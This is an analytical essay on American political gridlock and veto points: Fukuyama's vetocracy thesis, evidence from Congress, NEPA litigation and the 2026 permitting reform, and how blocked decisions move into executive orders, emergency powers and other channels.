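Francis Fukuyama's *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) and his *Foreign Affairs* essay from the same year, *America in Decay*, give the best-known account of American gridlock as a failure of the whole political system. Fukuyama took the idea of veto players from Tsebelis but argued more broadly that four things together had turned a system of checks into a vetocracy.

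The US Constitution creates an unusually large number of places where someone can stop a decision. In Britain, a prime minister with a united majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a budget as written, while an American president can only propose one.

The second cause of gridlock is polarization. For much of the twentieth century, the parties included conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans, so a president could find votes in both and the vetoes did limited damage. Once the parties sorted by ideology, each had reason to use every veto it held.

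An interest group has to win at every stage to pass a new law but only once to stop one. Fukuyama thought this favours well-organised minorities, such as an industry defending a tax break, over a larger public that would gain a little from reform.

The fourth is the role of courts. In many other democracies, officials apply regulations and negotiate with the people affected. Americans have tended to distrust officials and rely on lawsuits, which are slow and give anyone who can afford a lawyer a chance to cause delay. Congress meanwhile gives agencies detailed and sometimes contradictory instructions. The agencies then perform badly, and the public trusts them even less and demands more checks. Fukuyama called this decay because the people who benefit from the vetoes can use them to block attempts to remove those vetoes.

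After Trump first took office in 2017, Fukuyama acknowledged that the checks he had criticised were also restraining a president he considered dangerous. This is consistent with his earlier argument, since one can want strong courts to stop abuses of power and still want Congress to be able to pass a budget. But it shows how hard it is to remove only the harmful vetoes. Whoever weakens a check cannot know who will hold power next, and the harm from its absence may only become clear under a bad government.

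### Other explanations

Mayhew offered the most direct alternative in 2011, when he argued that most of the imbalances he had studied in American politics were short-term, tolerable or correctable. The next year, Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein blamed the behaviour of the Republican Party, which they called an "insurgent outlier", more than the number of vetoes. Binder takes a position between them. A model fitted to the years before 2001 predicted the next decade's gridlock fairly well on average, which suggests that the causes had not changed. But Binder saw little reason to expect polarization to decline soon.

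The political scientist Steven Teles thought the main problem was complexity. In *Kludgeocracy in America* (2013) he compared veto points to toll booths, where everyone who can stop a bill demands something in return for letting it through. Laws still pass, but they come out full of exceptions and special programmes. On this view, the number of laws passed could stay high while government worked less and less well.

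Others doubt that "gridlock" is the right word. In the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, Alan Wiseman says that he and Craig Volden found quite a lot of lawmaking in Congress after Congress, in an analysis going back to the 1970s. Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation make higher stakes laws likelier* reports that Clare Brock and colleagues found long periods of inaction on budgets and laws broken by sudden large changes, and that the pattern was stronger when the parties were further apart. One would expect something similar from Krehbiel's model, because a policy that nobody can adjust may drift until almost everyone wants to replace it.

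### How far the evidence supports him

The lawmaking data support the part of Fukuyama's argument that combines vetoes with polarization. Vetoes alone cannot explain why the share of important issues left unresolved was higher in 2012 than in the 1960s, because the Constitution's main checks were the same and the Senate had made filibusters easier to end in 1975. Jones found that polarization increases gridlock more when the president's party is further from the number of votes it needs, and Kirkland and Phillips found a similar interaction in state budgets. The 2025 shutdown happened under unified government because a polarized minority held enough seats to block a funding bill.

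The evidence that polarization causes gridlock is still weaker than it may look. Binder's data cover only 33 Congresses. Polarization also rose over the same decades as competition for control of Congress, and close competition gives the minority another reason to refuse a compromise. A minority that expects to win the next election may prefer to wait and pass its own bill.

The data do not support the stronger claim that American government cannot act. A 30% fall in landmark laws is a serious loss if most of those laws were good, but Congress still passes 70% as many. Congress also moved quickly when both parties saw an emergency. Binder counted eight salient issues that arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress acted on all eight by the end of 2002. It left just under half of the other salient issues unresolved. The same people under the same rules could agree when they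 wanted similar things, as Tsebelis's theory predicts.

Studies of Congress largely leave out interest groups and courts, the other half of Fukuyama's argument. If an industry persuades a committee chair to drop a bill before any hearing, the bill may not appear in a count of failures. Lawsuits usually come after Congress has passed a law and an agency has approved a project under it. Mayhew and Binder would both count that law as a success, even if the project was never built.

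## Environmental review lawsuits as vetoes over infrastructure

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study how a project would affect the environment before they build, fund or approve it. The act doesn't forbid any project, so an agency that has properly studied how a dam would destroy a valley may still approve the dam. Yet for more than fifty years, opponents of highways, pipelines and solar farms have used the act to delay and sometimes stop them. In *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure*, an essay in The American Interest, Fukuyama argues that the United States lags behind other Western countries in building infrastructure because its system is ruled by vetoes.

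### How a duty to study became a power to stop

Congress passed NEPA with little debate, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that legislators never discussed whether courts would review the environmental studies the act required. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the Atomic Energy Commission in the Calvert Cliffs case, holding that judges should check closely whether an agency had followed the procedure but leave the decision itself to the agency. That year another court halted construction of the Gillham Dam because the Army Corps of Engineers had not sufficiently assessed the alternatives. By March 1973 opponents had filed 363 lawsuits under the act, and courts had issued 51 injunctions.

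Procedure gave opponents this much power because an agency can always extend an environmental study. It can consider one more route for a road, or trace the road's effects one step further. A judge who would not overrule an agency's opinion that a road is worth building may still find that the agency overlooked a wetland. The remedy is more study, and courts have often stopped work until the agency finishes the study.

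An agency begins by choosing the level of review. Most actions are of a type that normally has no significant environmental effect, and these receive a "categorical exclusion", which takes little work. If the agency is unsure about the effects, it writes a short environmental assessment. A project likely to have significant effects needs an **environmental impact statement**. The agency announces that it is starting one, publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, invites public comments and answers them in a final version. It must then usually wait at least 30 days before formally approving the project.

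Opponents can then sue in federal court, where a judge examines the agency's records to see whether the agency considered what the law required and explained its reasoning. Until December 2026, a judge who found a serious flaw could cancel the approval, forbid work until the agency corrected the study, or let work continue while the agency corrected it. The agency could then approve the same project again.

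People who sue over a project are not veto players in Tsebelis's sense, because the project does not need their agreement. Like the House of Lords, they can only delay, but delay is enough to stop many projects.

### Why a failed lawsuit can still stop a project

Suppose a power plant would cost 100 to build and be worth 112 when finished. If building costs rise by 4% a year and the plant's value stays the same, a three-year lawsuit raises the cost to 112.5. The plant is then no longer worth building, even if the developer wins in court.

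The American Council on Renewable Energy, a trade group, complains in its *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee* that uncertainty about reviews and lawsuits makes it harder to raise money and order materials. Publicly funded projects have their own deadlines. Bennon and Wilson point out that contracts expire, cities cut budgets, and a project's political champion may leave office. Opponents may only need to delay a public project until the next election.

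The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 lawsuits over environmental reviews. The institute, which campaigns for easier permitting, presents the lawsuits as obstruction. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7% of projects spent more than six years there. For energy projects, the median time from the agency's approval to the final court decision was three years, whoever won. Courts found a legal flaw and required the agency to revise its review in only 26% of rulings, so most of this time was spent on reviews they upheld.

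These figures have drawn criticism. The institute's first study, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, counted only cases in the appeals courts. On the environmental law blog Legal Planet, *Collecting useful data on NEPA* objected that most cases start in a lower court and may never be appealed. Those that are appealed will naturally have lasted longer. *The Procedural Hangover* added lower-court cases, but Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) argues that many methodological problems remain, and that the institute's recommendations ignore limits it acknowledges in its own report.

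The report's main example shows how hard it is to measure the harm from a delay. In 2012 the US Forest Service approved the Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of forest in California to reduce wildfire damage. An environmental group sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a court agreed that the environmental study was inadequate and halted the work. It lifted the order in March 2018, after the Forest Service supplied more information, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site.

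The Breakthrough Institute argues that the lawsuit probably harmed the owl more than the project could have, though it concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. The site made up less than 1% of the million acres that burned. The court had lifted its injunction more than two years before the fire, so the injunction alone cannot explain why the work was still undone.

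### How often opponents sue

In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) estimated from 13 years of government data that opponents took only one in 450 NEPA decisions to court, and that the rate was falling. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 100 of 355 large transport and energy projects, or 28%.

As with the counts of failed bills in Congress, the two results differ mainly because their denominators differ. Ruple and Race counted all decisions, at least nine in ten of which are categorical exclusions for minor actions, while Bennon and Wilson counted only projects that needed a full impact statement. The lower figure is fair evidence against the claim that lawsuits hold up most of what the government does, but the higher one is more useful for judging their effect on large infrastructure.

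The 28% figure includes suits under any law. Of the 100 projects challenged in court, 89 faced a claim under NEPA, or 25% of all projects in the data. The data cover only projects that completed a final statement between 2010 and 2018, so they leave out projects that sponsors abandoned earlier or never proposed. Many energy projects on private land need no federal review, so the table's rate for solar farms does not apply to solar farms in general.

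| Type of project | Number in the data | Average length of review | Share taken to court | Share cancelled by late 2022 | Share still unfinished in late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 2.4 years | 64% | 32% | 9% |
| Wind | 13 | 3.6 years | 38% | 31% | 15% |
| Highway improvement | 71 | 7.1 years | 20% | 14% | 46% |
| New highway | 31 | 9.6 years | 26% | 6% | 65% |

Bennon and Wilson think that private money explains much of the difference. Investors in a solar farm lose money while they wait, so they prefer to finish the study quickly and risk a lawsuit. A state highway department spends public money and can keep revising its study until opponents have little left to challenge. Highways also take longer to build for engineering reasons, and some of the unfinished ones may still be cancelled.

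In the same data, projects that went to court were more likely to be cancelled. This doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the cancellations, because opponents may choose to fight projects that already lack money or public support. Bennon and Wilson also found fewer cancellations in states with strict environmental laws of their own. They suggest that sponsors in those states may put forward only projects with strong political backing.

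### Who sues and who wins

Non-profits took part in 75% of the judgments in the Breakthrough Institute's data, and one group appeared in 28% of the rulings on energy projects. Forest management drew more lawsuits than any other activity. Full impact statements accounted for about 1% of reviews but 37% of lower-court and 42% of appeals-court rulings.

Agencies win most cases, but many of the lawsuits may still have merit. Bennon and Wilson describe a study by David Adelman and Robert Glicksman of cases from 2001 to 2015, which found that environmental groups won substantially more often than other plaintiffs. Adelman and Glicksman argued that groups suing merely to cause delay would have won less often. They also found that about 35% of cases in the lower courts ended in a settlement. An agency with a weak environmental review has good reason to settle, so rulings alone may understate how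 often the plaintiffs had a valid complaint.

The result also depended on the court and on who was president. Plaintiffs were twice as likely to win in lower courts within the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, as in lower courts elsewhere. They were also twice as likely to win in the lower courts under George W. Bush as under Barack Obama. An agency that cannot predict what a judge will require has reason to write a review that would satisfy the strictest one.

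### Writing documents for a judge

Between June and August 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages long. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices. Official guidance had recommended a limit of 150 pages since 1978, or 300 for unusually complex projects. A few very long documents raise the average, but the think tank R Street (2021) reports that the median peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019.

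Bennon and Wilson attribute much of this growth to "litigation proofing". Judges usually accept an agency's conclusions about an effect it has studied, but are less forgiving if it left out an effect or an alternative. Opponents therefore look for omissions, and agencies try to leave none. Officials risk little by adding an unnecessary chapter, but may lose the case if they omit a necessary one. Drug regulators face a similar imbalance of blame. In environmental review, it leads to more paperwork and longer reviews, but few outright refusals.

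In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed a full environmental impact statement. Bennon and Wilson found that agencies were more likely to have written a supplemental statement for projects that ended up in court. They doubt that the supplemental statements provoked the lawsuits, and think it more likely that the agencies expected to be sued.

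Preparing the documents is a small part of the expense of environmental review. The Department of Energy paid contractors and others an average of $5.8 million for each impact statement between 2003 and 2012, a small sum compared with the price of a large power plant. Project sponsors may pay far more to avoid lawsuits. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a highway underground, signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset the project's effects, and these agreements accounted for half its cost.

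In Los Angeles, environmental and community groups won an injunction against the Century Freeway in 1972. California settled in 1979 and agreed, among other things, to build new housing expected to cost $300 million. The original budget for the whole freeway was $500 million. The road opened in 1993 and cost about $2.2 billion. According to the legal scholar Robert Kagan, hardly anyone opposed building it, even in the communities along the route. The plaintiffs' power to block the road was valuable because it got them a better offer, as in Cameron's account of presidential vetoes. Some of that money was fair compensation for real harm, so not all of it was waste.

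### What happened to highway costs

Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow (2019) studied what American states spent on interstate highways between 1956 and 1993. Bennon and Wilson report that spending per mile more than tripled after adjusting for inflation, although the prices of labour and materials hardly changed.

Brooks and Liscow attribute the increase to "citizen voice", residents' growing ability to influence what the government builds near them. Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for nearly all of the growth in costs, though expensive land was not the main reason. Richer areas had costlier highways only after 1970. Later highways also had more bends and more structures such as bridges, as one would expect if residents had persuaded planners to route them around or over things.

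The timing fits NEPA, but also the wider environmental movement, stricter state laws and a general loss of trust in highway planners. Richer residents may also want quieter roads and be willing to have the government pay for them. The study is good evidence that local opposition became expensive after 1970, but it cannot show how much of the expense came from NEPA lawsuits.

In a database of more than 900 urban rail projects in 59 countries, the United States is the sixth most expensive place to build. The five costlier countries put over 65% of their track in tunnels, compared with 37% in the United States. Many European countries also require environmental studies, under laws partly modelled on NEPA, so this requirement cannot explain the whole difference in cost. American construction has also become less productive. Output per construction worker was 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while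 the rest of the economy became much more productive.

### The case for keeping review

About 99% of federal actions receive a shorter review instead of a full environmental impact statement, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The median time to complete a full statement also fell, from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024.

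The council measures the time from an agency's public notice to its final statement, so the figures leave out earlier preparation and later lawsuits. They also exclude statements that agencies withdrew. A review can also run long for reasons other than NEPA. Work may stop because a developer changes the design, funding runs out or another agency is slow to reply, and the council did not adjust for such pauses.

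Other researchers have found that small budgets and staff turnover slow reviews. If too few biologists are available to survey a site, restricting lawsuits will not speed up the survey. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) therefore urges Congress to fund more agency staff.

Hasty reviews may also bring more lawsuits. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent longer on their reviews faced fewer challenges, and R Street found that longer preparation was associated with more victories in court. Both warn that speeding up reviews could backfire. But agencies also differ in the work they do. The Forest Service works quickly and attracts many lawsuits, and people might sue over logging however careful its reviews were.

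The benefits are harder to count. A planner who moves a road away from a marsh because the study revealed a problem may leave no record that the review changed the route. Bennon and Wilson, who are critical of the lawsuits, still think NEPA has probably benefited the environment, because agencies that must look for harm and compare alternatives will sometimes choose a less harmful one. They admit that nobody can prove this without knowing what would have happened if the act had never passed. The act's total cost is unknowable for the same reason.

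Some challenges have a clearer benefit. In September 2026 an appeals board within the Department of the Interior suspended approval of the first data centre on federal land, in Nevada. Officials had relied on a review written for a solar power plant. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that the board thought environmental groups were likely to prove a violation of NEPA. A data centre and a solar plant can affect the same site very differently, so the objection is substantive, whether or not the data centre should be built.

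*Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, cites earlier research which found that renewable energy projects move through NEPA review faster than the average project, and that much of their development time falls outside the NEPA process. It also notes that little information exists on how lawsuits affect infrastructure projects. Even a complete record of lawsuits would leave out the wind farms that developers never proposed because they feared being sued.

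### Seven County and the lower courts

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned railway of about 88 miles in north-eastern Utah, which would mainly carry crude oil. An appeals court had faulted the impact statement for not fully examining the effects of extra oil drilling and refining. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the railway. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the question "is not close", as quoted by the MGKF Litigation Blog, which a law firm publishes.

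The justices ruled 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not taking part. According to the law firm Milbank (2025), the three liberal justices did not join Kavanaugh's opinion. That opinion also requires courts to defer to an agency's choices about a study's scope and detail. This addresses the main cause of litigation proofing. Agencies had been writing so much because they could not tell how much a judge would require.

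WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), another law firm's review, examined dozens of later rulings and found that lower courts consistently deferred to agencies. An agency can still lose if it breaks a specific rule or fails to explain itself. According to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*, plaintiffs have responded by spending less effort on attacking an agency's methods and more on showing that it ignored concrete evidence of harm.

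The agencies' success rate has not yet changed dramatically. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* (Danko, Hernandez and Wagner) counts 22 wins for agencies in the appeals courts that year, three losses and six mixed results. Plaintiffs won at least something in 29% of these cases, close to the 26% of earlier rulings in which courts found a flaw, by the Breakthrough Institute's count. The two sets of cases are not strictly comparable, and some of the 2025 decisions predate the Supreme Court's ruling. Plaintiffs may also drop weaker cases when the law turns against them, which would leave the success rate unchanged while the number of lawsuits fell. The number of new suits and the length of new impact statements would be better signs of whether the ruling has worked.

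### New limits on lawsuits

Congress has gone further than the Court. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would have shortened the time allowed for lawsuits and limited what judges could order. A broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), became law instead. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026.

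Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that opponents must now sue within 150 days, where they previously had up to six years. Only those who commented during the public comment period can sue. If a court finds a flaw in a review, it can only send the review back to the agency for correction and can no longer cancel the approval.

The shorter deadline may matter less than it seems. In the Breakthrough Institute's data, opponents typically filed their first challenge within six months of the approval, so many would need to act only slightly sooner. The deadline's main benefit is that a developer who has not been sued after 150 days can borrow and build with more confidence. Requiring opponents to comment first should reveal some problems while they are still easy to fix, but it also gives opponents a reason to raise every objection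 they can think of.

The limit on remedies changes much more, because construction can now continue by default while the agency corrects its study, whereas previously the project could stand idle. This protects a good project from a long delay over a minor omission, but if the study missed something serious, the correction may come after the forest has been cleared. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that the act will be almost impossible to enforce against an agency acting in bad faith. Sankar writes for Earthjustice, which brings many such lawsuits, but the concern is reasonable, because an agency has less reason to write a good study if it loses nothing by writing a poor one.

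Supporters disagree about what the law is for. Lavelle and Gearino (2026) report in *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* that clean energy advocates thought the changes crucial for moving away from fossil fuels, while some environmentalists were sceptical. Portuondo (2026) points out in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write the bill, wanted more renewable energy, which Trump has shown little wish to support. Limits on lawsuits help only projects that an agency has already approved, so they would not help a wind farm if the administration refused the permit.

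It is too early to know what effect BAAJA will have. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and the White House's figure of $1.5 trillion in new energy investment is a forecast.

In June 2025 California exempted most new housing on vacant or underused urban land from the state's environmental review law, along with some other projects such as child-care centres. An exemption removes both the environmental study and the lawsuits over it, so it best suits projects whose effects are well understood. Few of the exempted buildings can have been finished yet, and high interest rates and building costs will make the exemption's effect hard to isolate.

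Britain kept its reviews but gave opponents fewer attempts to challenge major infrastructure in court. A challenger needs a judge's permission to bring a case, and could previously ask up to three times: in writing, at a hearing and then in the Court of Appeal. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 removes the written stage, and removes the appeal if the judge at the hearing finds the case totally without merit. Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic shows why repeated attempts matter. If each judge has a 10% chance of wrongly letting a hopeless case proceed, and the judges err independently, a challenger has a 27% chance of getting through with three attempts, compared with 10% with one. A hopeless case that fails after a single attempt also delays the project much less.

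## Where decisions go when the reviewed route is blocked

A veto stops a proposal in one channel, but its supporters usually still want it. **Displacement** occurs when they turn to another channel, often one with fewer checks.

In early 2021 Democrats in Congress tried to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. They lacked the 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, so they put the increase into a budget reconciliation bill. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, said the increase did not belong there because its effect on the budget was incidental. In April President Biden ordered a $15 minimum for people working on federal contracts. The government expected the order to raise pay for about 330,000 workers, whereas the proposed law would have raised it for about 17 million. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

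People choosing between channels compare how much money and effort each one takes, how much it can achieve and who can stop it. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to a president, and an executive order on the same subject would be worth 40 because it covers fewer people and may not last. If the law has a 60% chance of passing and the order has a 75% chance of surviving in court, the law has the higher expected value, 60 against 30. If opponents in Congress cut the law's chance to 20%, its expected value falls to 20 and the order becomes the better choice. The law would be better again if judges reduced the order's chance of survival below 50%. How well a veto in one channel protects the status quo therefore depends on the checks in the others.

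### Executive orders

An executive order tells federal officials how to carry out the law. It takes effect unless somebody stops it, so the president's opponents have to change the status quo instead of defending it. *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2015) summarises a model by the political scientist William Howell in which Congress can pass a law to reverse an order, and courts can strike it down if it exceeds the discretion that the Constitution and existing laws give the president.

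Krehbiel's line of 100 senators helps to explain why the disagreement that keeps Congress from passing a law often keeps it from reversing an order too. In the earlier example, the president was on the far left and no law could change a status quo between the 34th and 60th senators. Suppose the status quo is at 50 and the president moves it to 34 by order. Congress cannot move it back, because the 34th senator won't help to override his veto. But if he moves it to 20, the 34th senator would prefer anything between 20 and 48, so Congress can override his veto and set the policy at 48. The president does best to stop at 34, or earlier if the courts would not allow so large a move.

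In December 2010 the House passed a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children, but it failed in the Senate with only 55 votes. In 2012 the Obama administration protected many of the same people from deportation through the Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals programme (DACA), but could not offer them citizenship. Kaufman and Rogowski (2023), in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, point out that DACA was issued as a Department of Homeland Security memorandum, so a count of executive orders would miss one of Obama's best-known decisions.

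### Emergency powers

Many American laws give the president extra powers during a national emergency, which the president can declare alone. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in each chamber. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress had to change the procedure, and the president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency.

In February 2019, after a long government shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border. He had asked for $5.7 billion. He declared an emergency and took billions more from military budgets. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him. He could therefore keep money he had lacked the majority in Congress to get by law, as long as a third of one chamber backed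 his veto.

Trump used emergency powers on a much larger scale in 2025. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and claimed that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allowed him to impose tariffs in response (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The initial rates included 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026, *The Supreme Court Update*). The Cato Institute, which opposed the tariffs, says they raised import taxes to their highest level since the 1930s.

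The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs on 20 February 2026. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court held that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. By then the government had collected over $130 billion. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* adds that within hours the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling moved the decision into yet another channel, with tighter limits.

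The tariffs are a less clear case of displacement than the border wall. Trump's party controlled both chambers, and he imposed the tariffs without first asking Congress to vote on them, so we can't tell whether it would have refused. He may have bypassed Congress to act faster, or to be free to change the rates whenever he liked.

### Old laws, lawsuits and bills that have to pass

In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. The Obama administration turned to the Clean Air Act, which Congress had passed in 1970 with other pollutants in mind. Massachusetts and other states had already opened that route by suing the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases. In 2007 the Supreme Court agreed with them that the act covered these gases.

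In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency issued the Clean Power Plan, which would have pushed electricity companies to replace coal with gas and renewable energy. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect and ruled in 2022 that Congress had not clearly authorized it. The Court applied the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. In the Niskanen Center interview *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023), host Matt Grossmann observed that the Court now also considers whether a president acted alone because Congress would not pass the policy. A failed bill can therefore make it riskier for a president to pursue the same policy without Congress.

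Besides using reconciliation, legislators can attach a bill that might stall on its own to an omnibus, a large package that Congress has to pass to keep the government open. In March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets American investigators demand data that American companies store abroad, as part of a spending bill of more than 2,000 pages. No committee had voted on the act. Both chambers and the president still had to approve the omnibus, so there were as many veto players as before. But anyone who wanted to stop the CLOUD Act had to block the government's funding too. The default outcome was therefore a lapse in funding, which was much further from what most of them wanted.

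### Ways around a single country's veto

International bodies that require unanimity face the same pressure. The United Nations Security Council can order military action, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so it could not veto support for South Korea. When the Soviet delegate returned and started to use the veto, the United States and its allies turned to the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and none has a veto. In November the Assembly adopted the **Uniting for Peace** resolution, which lets it meet in emergency session and recommend measures, including the use of force, when a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace.

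UN General Assembly recommendations are not binding, so this route has fewer vetoes but less power to make states comply. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed a Security Council call for Israel to withdraw from Egypt, then attacked Egypt. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and set up a peacekeeping force, and British and French troops soon left, although American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more. In 2022 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. Days later the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia continued the war.

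European Union sanctions normally require unanimity, and governments had to renew them every six months, so Hungary alone could have released about €210 billion in frozen Russian central bank assets by refusing to renew them. In December 2025 the EU moved the freeze to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority and without a vote in the European Parliament. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the change but could not block it. The freeze no longer needs renewing, so the assets now stay frozen by default.

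Article 122 left Hungary with other vetoes, and a few months later Hungary used one to hold up the EU's loan to Ukraine. Governments that use the article also risk a lawsuit over whether there is a real economic emergency. In 2025 the European Parliament sued over the article's use for a €150 billion defence lending scheme that Parliament did not get to vote on.

### Do presidents act alone more under divided government?

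These cases are easy to find because people remember them. If displacement is common, presidents should act alone more often when their opponents control Congress. Yet Howell and several others found that modern presidents issue fewer executive orders under divided government, while some researchers found no effect or found that they issue more. Chiou and Rothenberg argue in *The Enigma of Presidential Power* (2017) that presidents often hold back because they worry about challenging Congress and the courts. Congress can also resist an order without passing a law.

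Bolton and Thrower suspected that the answer depends on **legislative capacity**, the resources a legislature has to write detailed laws and watch what officials do. The committees of both chambers had just over 300 staff in total in 1914 and more than 3,000 a century later. Before 1946, Congress often borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to oversee. A Congress without its own experts tends to pass vague laws, which leave a president more room to issue orders.

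They counted non-ceremonial executive orders from 1905 to 2013 and divided the period at 1945, when Congress was starting to hire many more staff. Divided government was associated with 55% more orders a year before 1945 and 10% fewer afterwards. They also found that the effect of divided government varied with Congress's spending on itself and the size of its committee staffs, as their theory predicts.

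The earlier result rests on little evidence, because opponents controlled at least one chamber for only about six of the 40 years, at the end of the Taft, Wilson and Hoover presidencies. The later result is small, and it falls just short of statistical significance if the second period starts in 1946 or 1947.

*Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* (Barber, Bolton and Thrower, 2019) extends the argument to American states. It concludes that governors' willingness to act alone depends on whether an opposed legislature can retaliate, and that high polarization and narrow majorities give governors more freedom. This fits the example of the 34th senator, since a legislature that can't assemble a large majority can't override a veto.

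Kaufman and Rogowski raised the more basic objection that executive orders are only one form a president's decision can take. They collected 33,921 directives from 1946 to 2020, including proclamations, memoranda and orders from agencies. Using a computer model to analyze the wording, they estimated that an average of 80 a year were important. The table gives the changes their estimates imply, after adjusting for who was president, inflation, war and other factors.

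| Type of important directive | Number issued under divided government, compared with unified | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | 5% fewer | No |
| Proclamations | 17% more | No |
| Memoranda and other types | 48% more | Yes |
| All types | 25% more | Yes |

A separate analysis of 6,012 important directives found that presidents were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to use an executive order or proclamation under divided government. They did not shift away from orders and proclamations for unimportant directives, where there is less to hide. Kaufman and Rogowski think presidents prefer memoranda under divided government because memoranda attract less attention. A 1935 law requires the government to publish executive orders and proclamations but not memoranda.

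This is the best evidence that gridlock displaces decisions, and it explains why earlier studies seemed to show restraint. Kaufman and Rogowski found the overall increase in all 64 versions of the statistical model they tried. But they acknowledge that their study is observational and that they cannot count directives a president wanted to issue but gave up on. The model they used to identify important directives was also trained mainly on executive orders, so it may be less accurate for memoranda.

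A count of directives can mislead in the other direction too. *The Dual Executive* argues that presidents issue some orders to carry out what Congress wants. Such orders may be more common under unified government, when Congress passes more laws that the president likes. If so, including them in the count would hide some of the displacement. Presidents may also act alone for reasons unrelated to vetoes. Trump issued 217 executive orders in the first ten months of his second term, although his party controlled Congress. Presidents had averaged 46 a year over the previous five decades. Some of Trump's orders would have been memoranda or press releases under earlier presidents, so the counts overstate the difference in what the orders achieved.

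### What displacement costs

A bill normally passes through committees, amendments and votes in two chambers, and each stage gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. A president can skip these stages by issuing an order. In the Niskanen Center interview, Rogowski said that many orders in Trump's first term seemed to come from the top without much review by officials, which may explain why the administration had to revise some and defend others in court. Other presidents' orders have often begun as drafts by the agencies that would carry them out, so a president can bypass Congress and still get advice.

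Decisions made this way are also easier to reverse. Biden ended Trump's border emergency on his first day in office. Rogowski notes that many of the directives recent presidents issued in their first week revoked a predecessor's directive or restored one the predecessor had revoked. Businesses and families then have to plan around rules that may last only four years. But reversal is not always quick. Trump tried to end DACA in 2017, and the Supreme Court stopped him in 2020 because his administration had not properly considered the consequences.

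Courts still limit what a president can do alone, as in the tariff ruling, and so do elections. In the same programme, the political scientist Dino Christenson argued that presidents take few major unilateral actions because they fear the public's reaction. But most of these checks come after the decision. A veto in Congress would have prevented the tariffs, whereas the Court's ruling came after importers had paid them for about a year. Voters can't punish a president for a memorandum they never hear about. Kaufman and Rogowski add that secrecy might occasionally help, by letting a president choose a sound policy that would be unpopular at first.

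Whether displacement is harmful depends on whether the original veto wrongly rejected a good proposal. The DACA memorandum, for example, will look like a partial repair to someone who thinks the Senate was wrong to block the immigration bill in 2010, and like evasion to someone who thinks the Senate was right.

### Export controls on AI models

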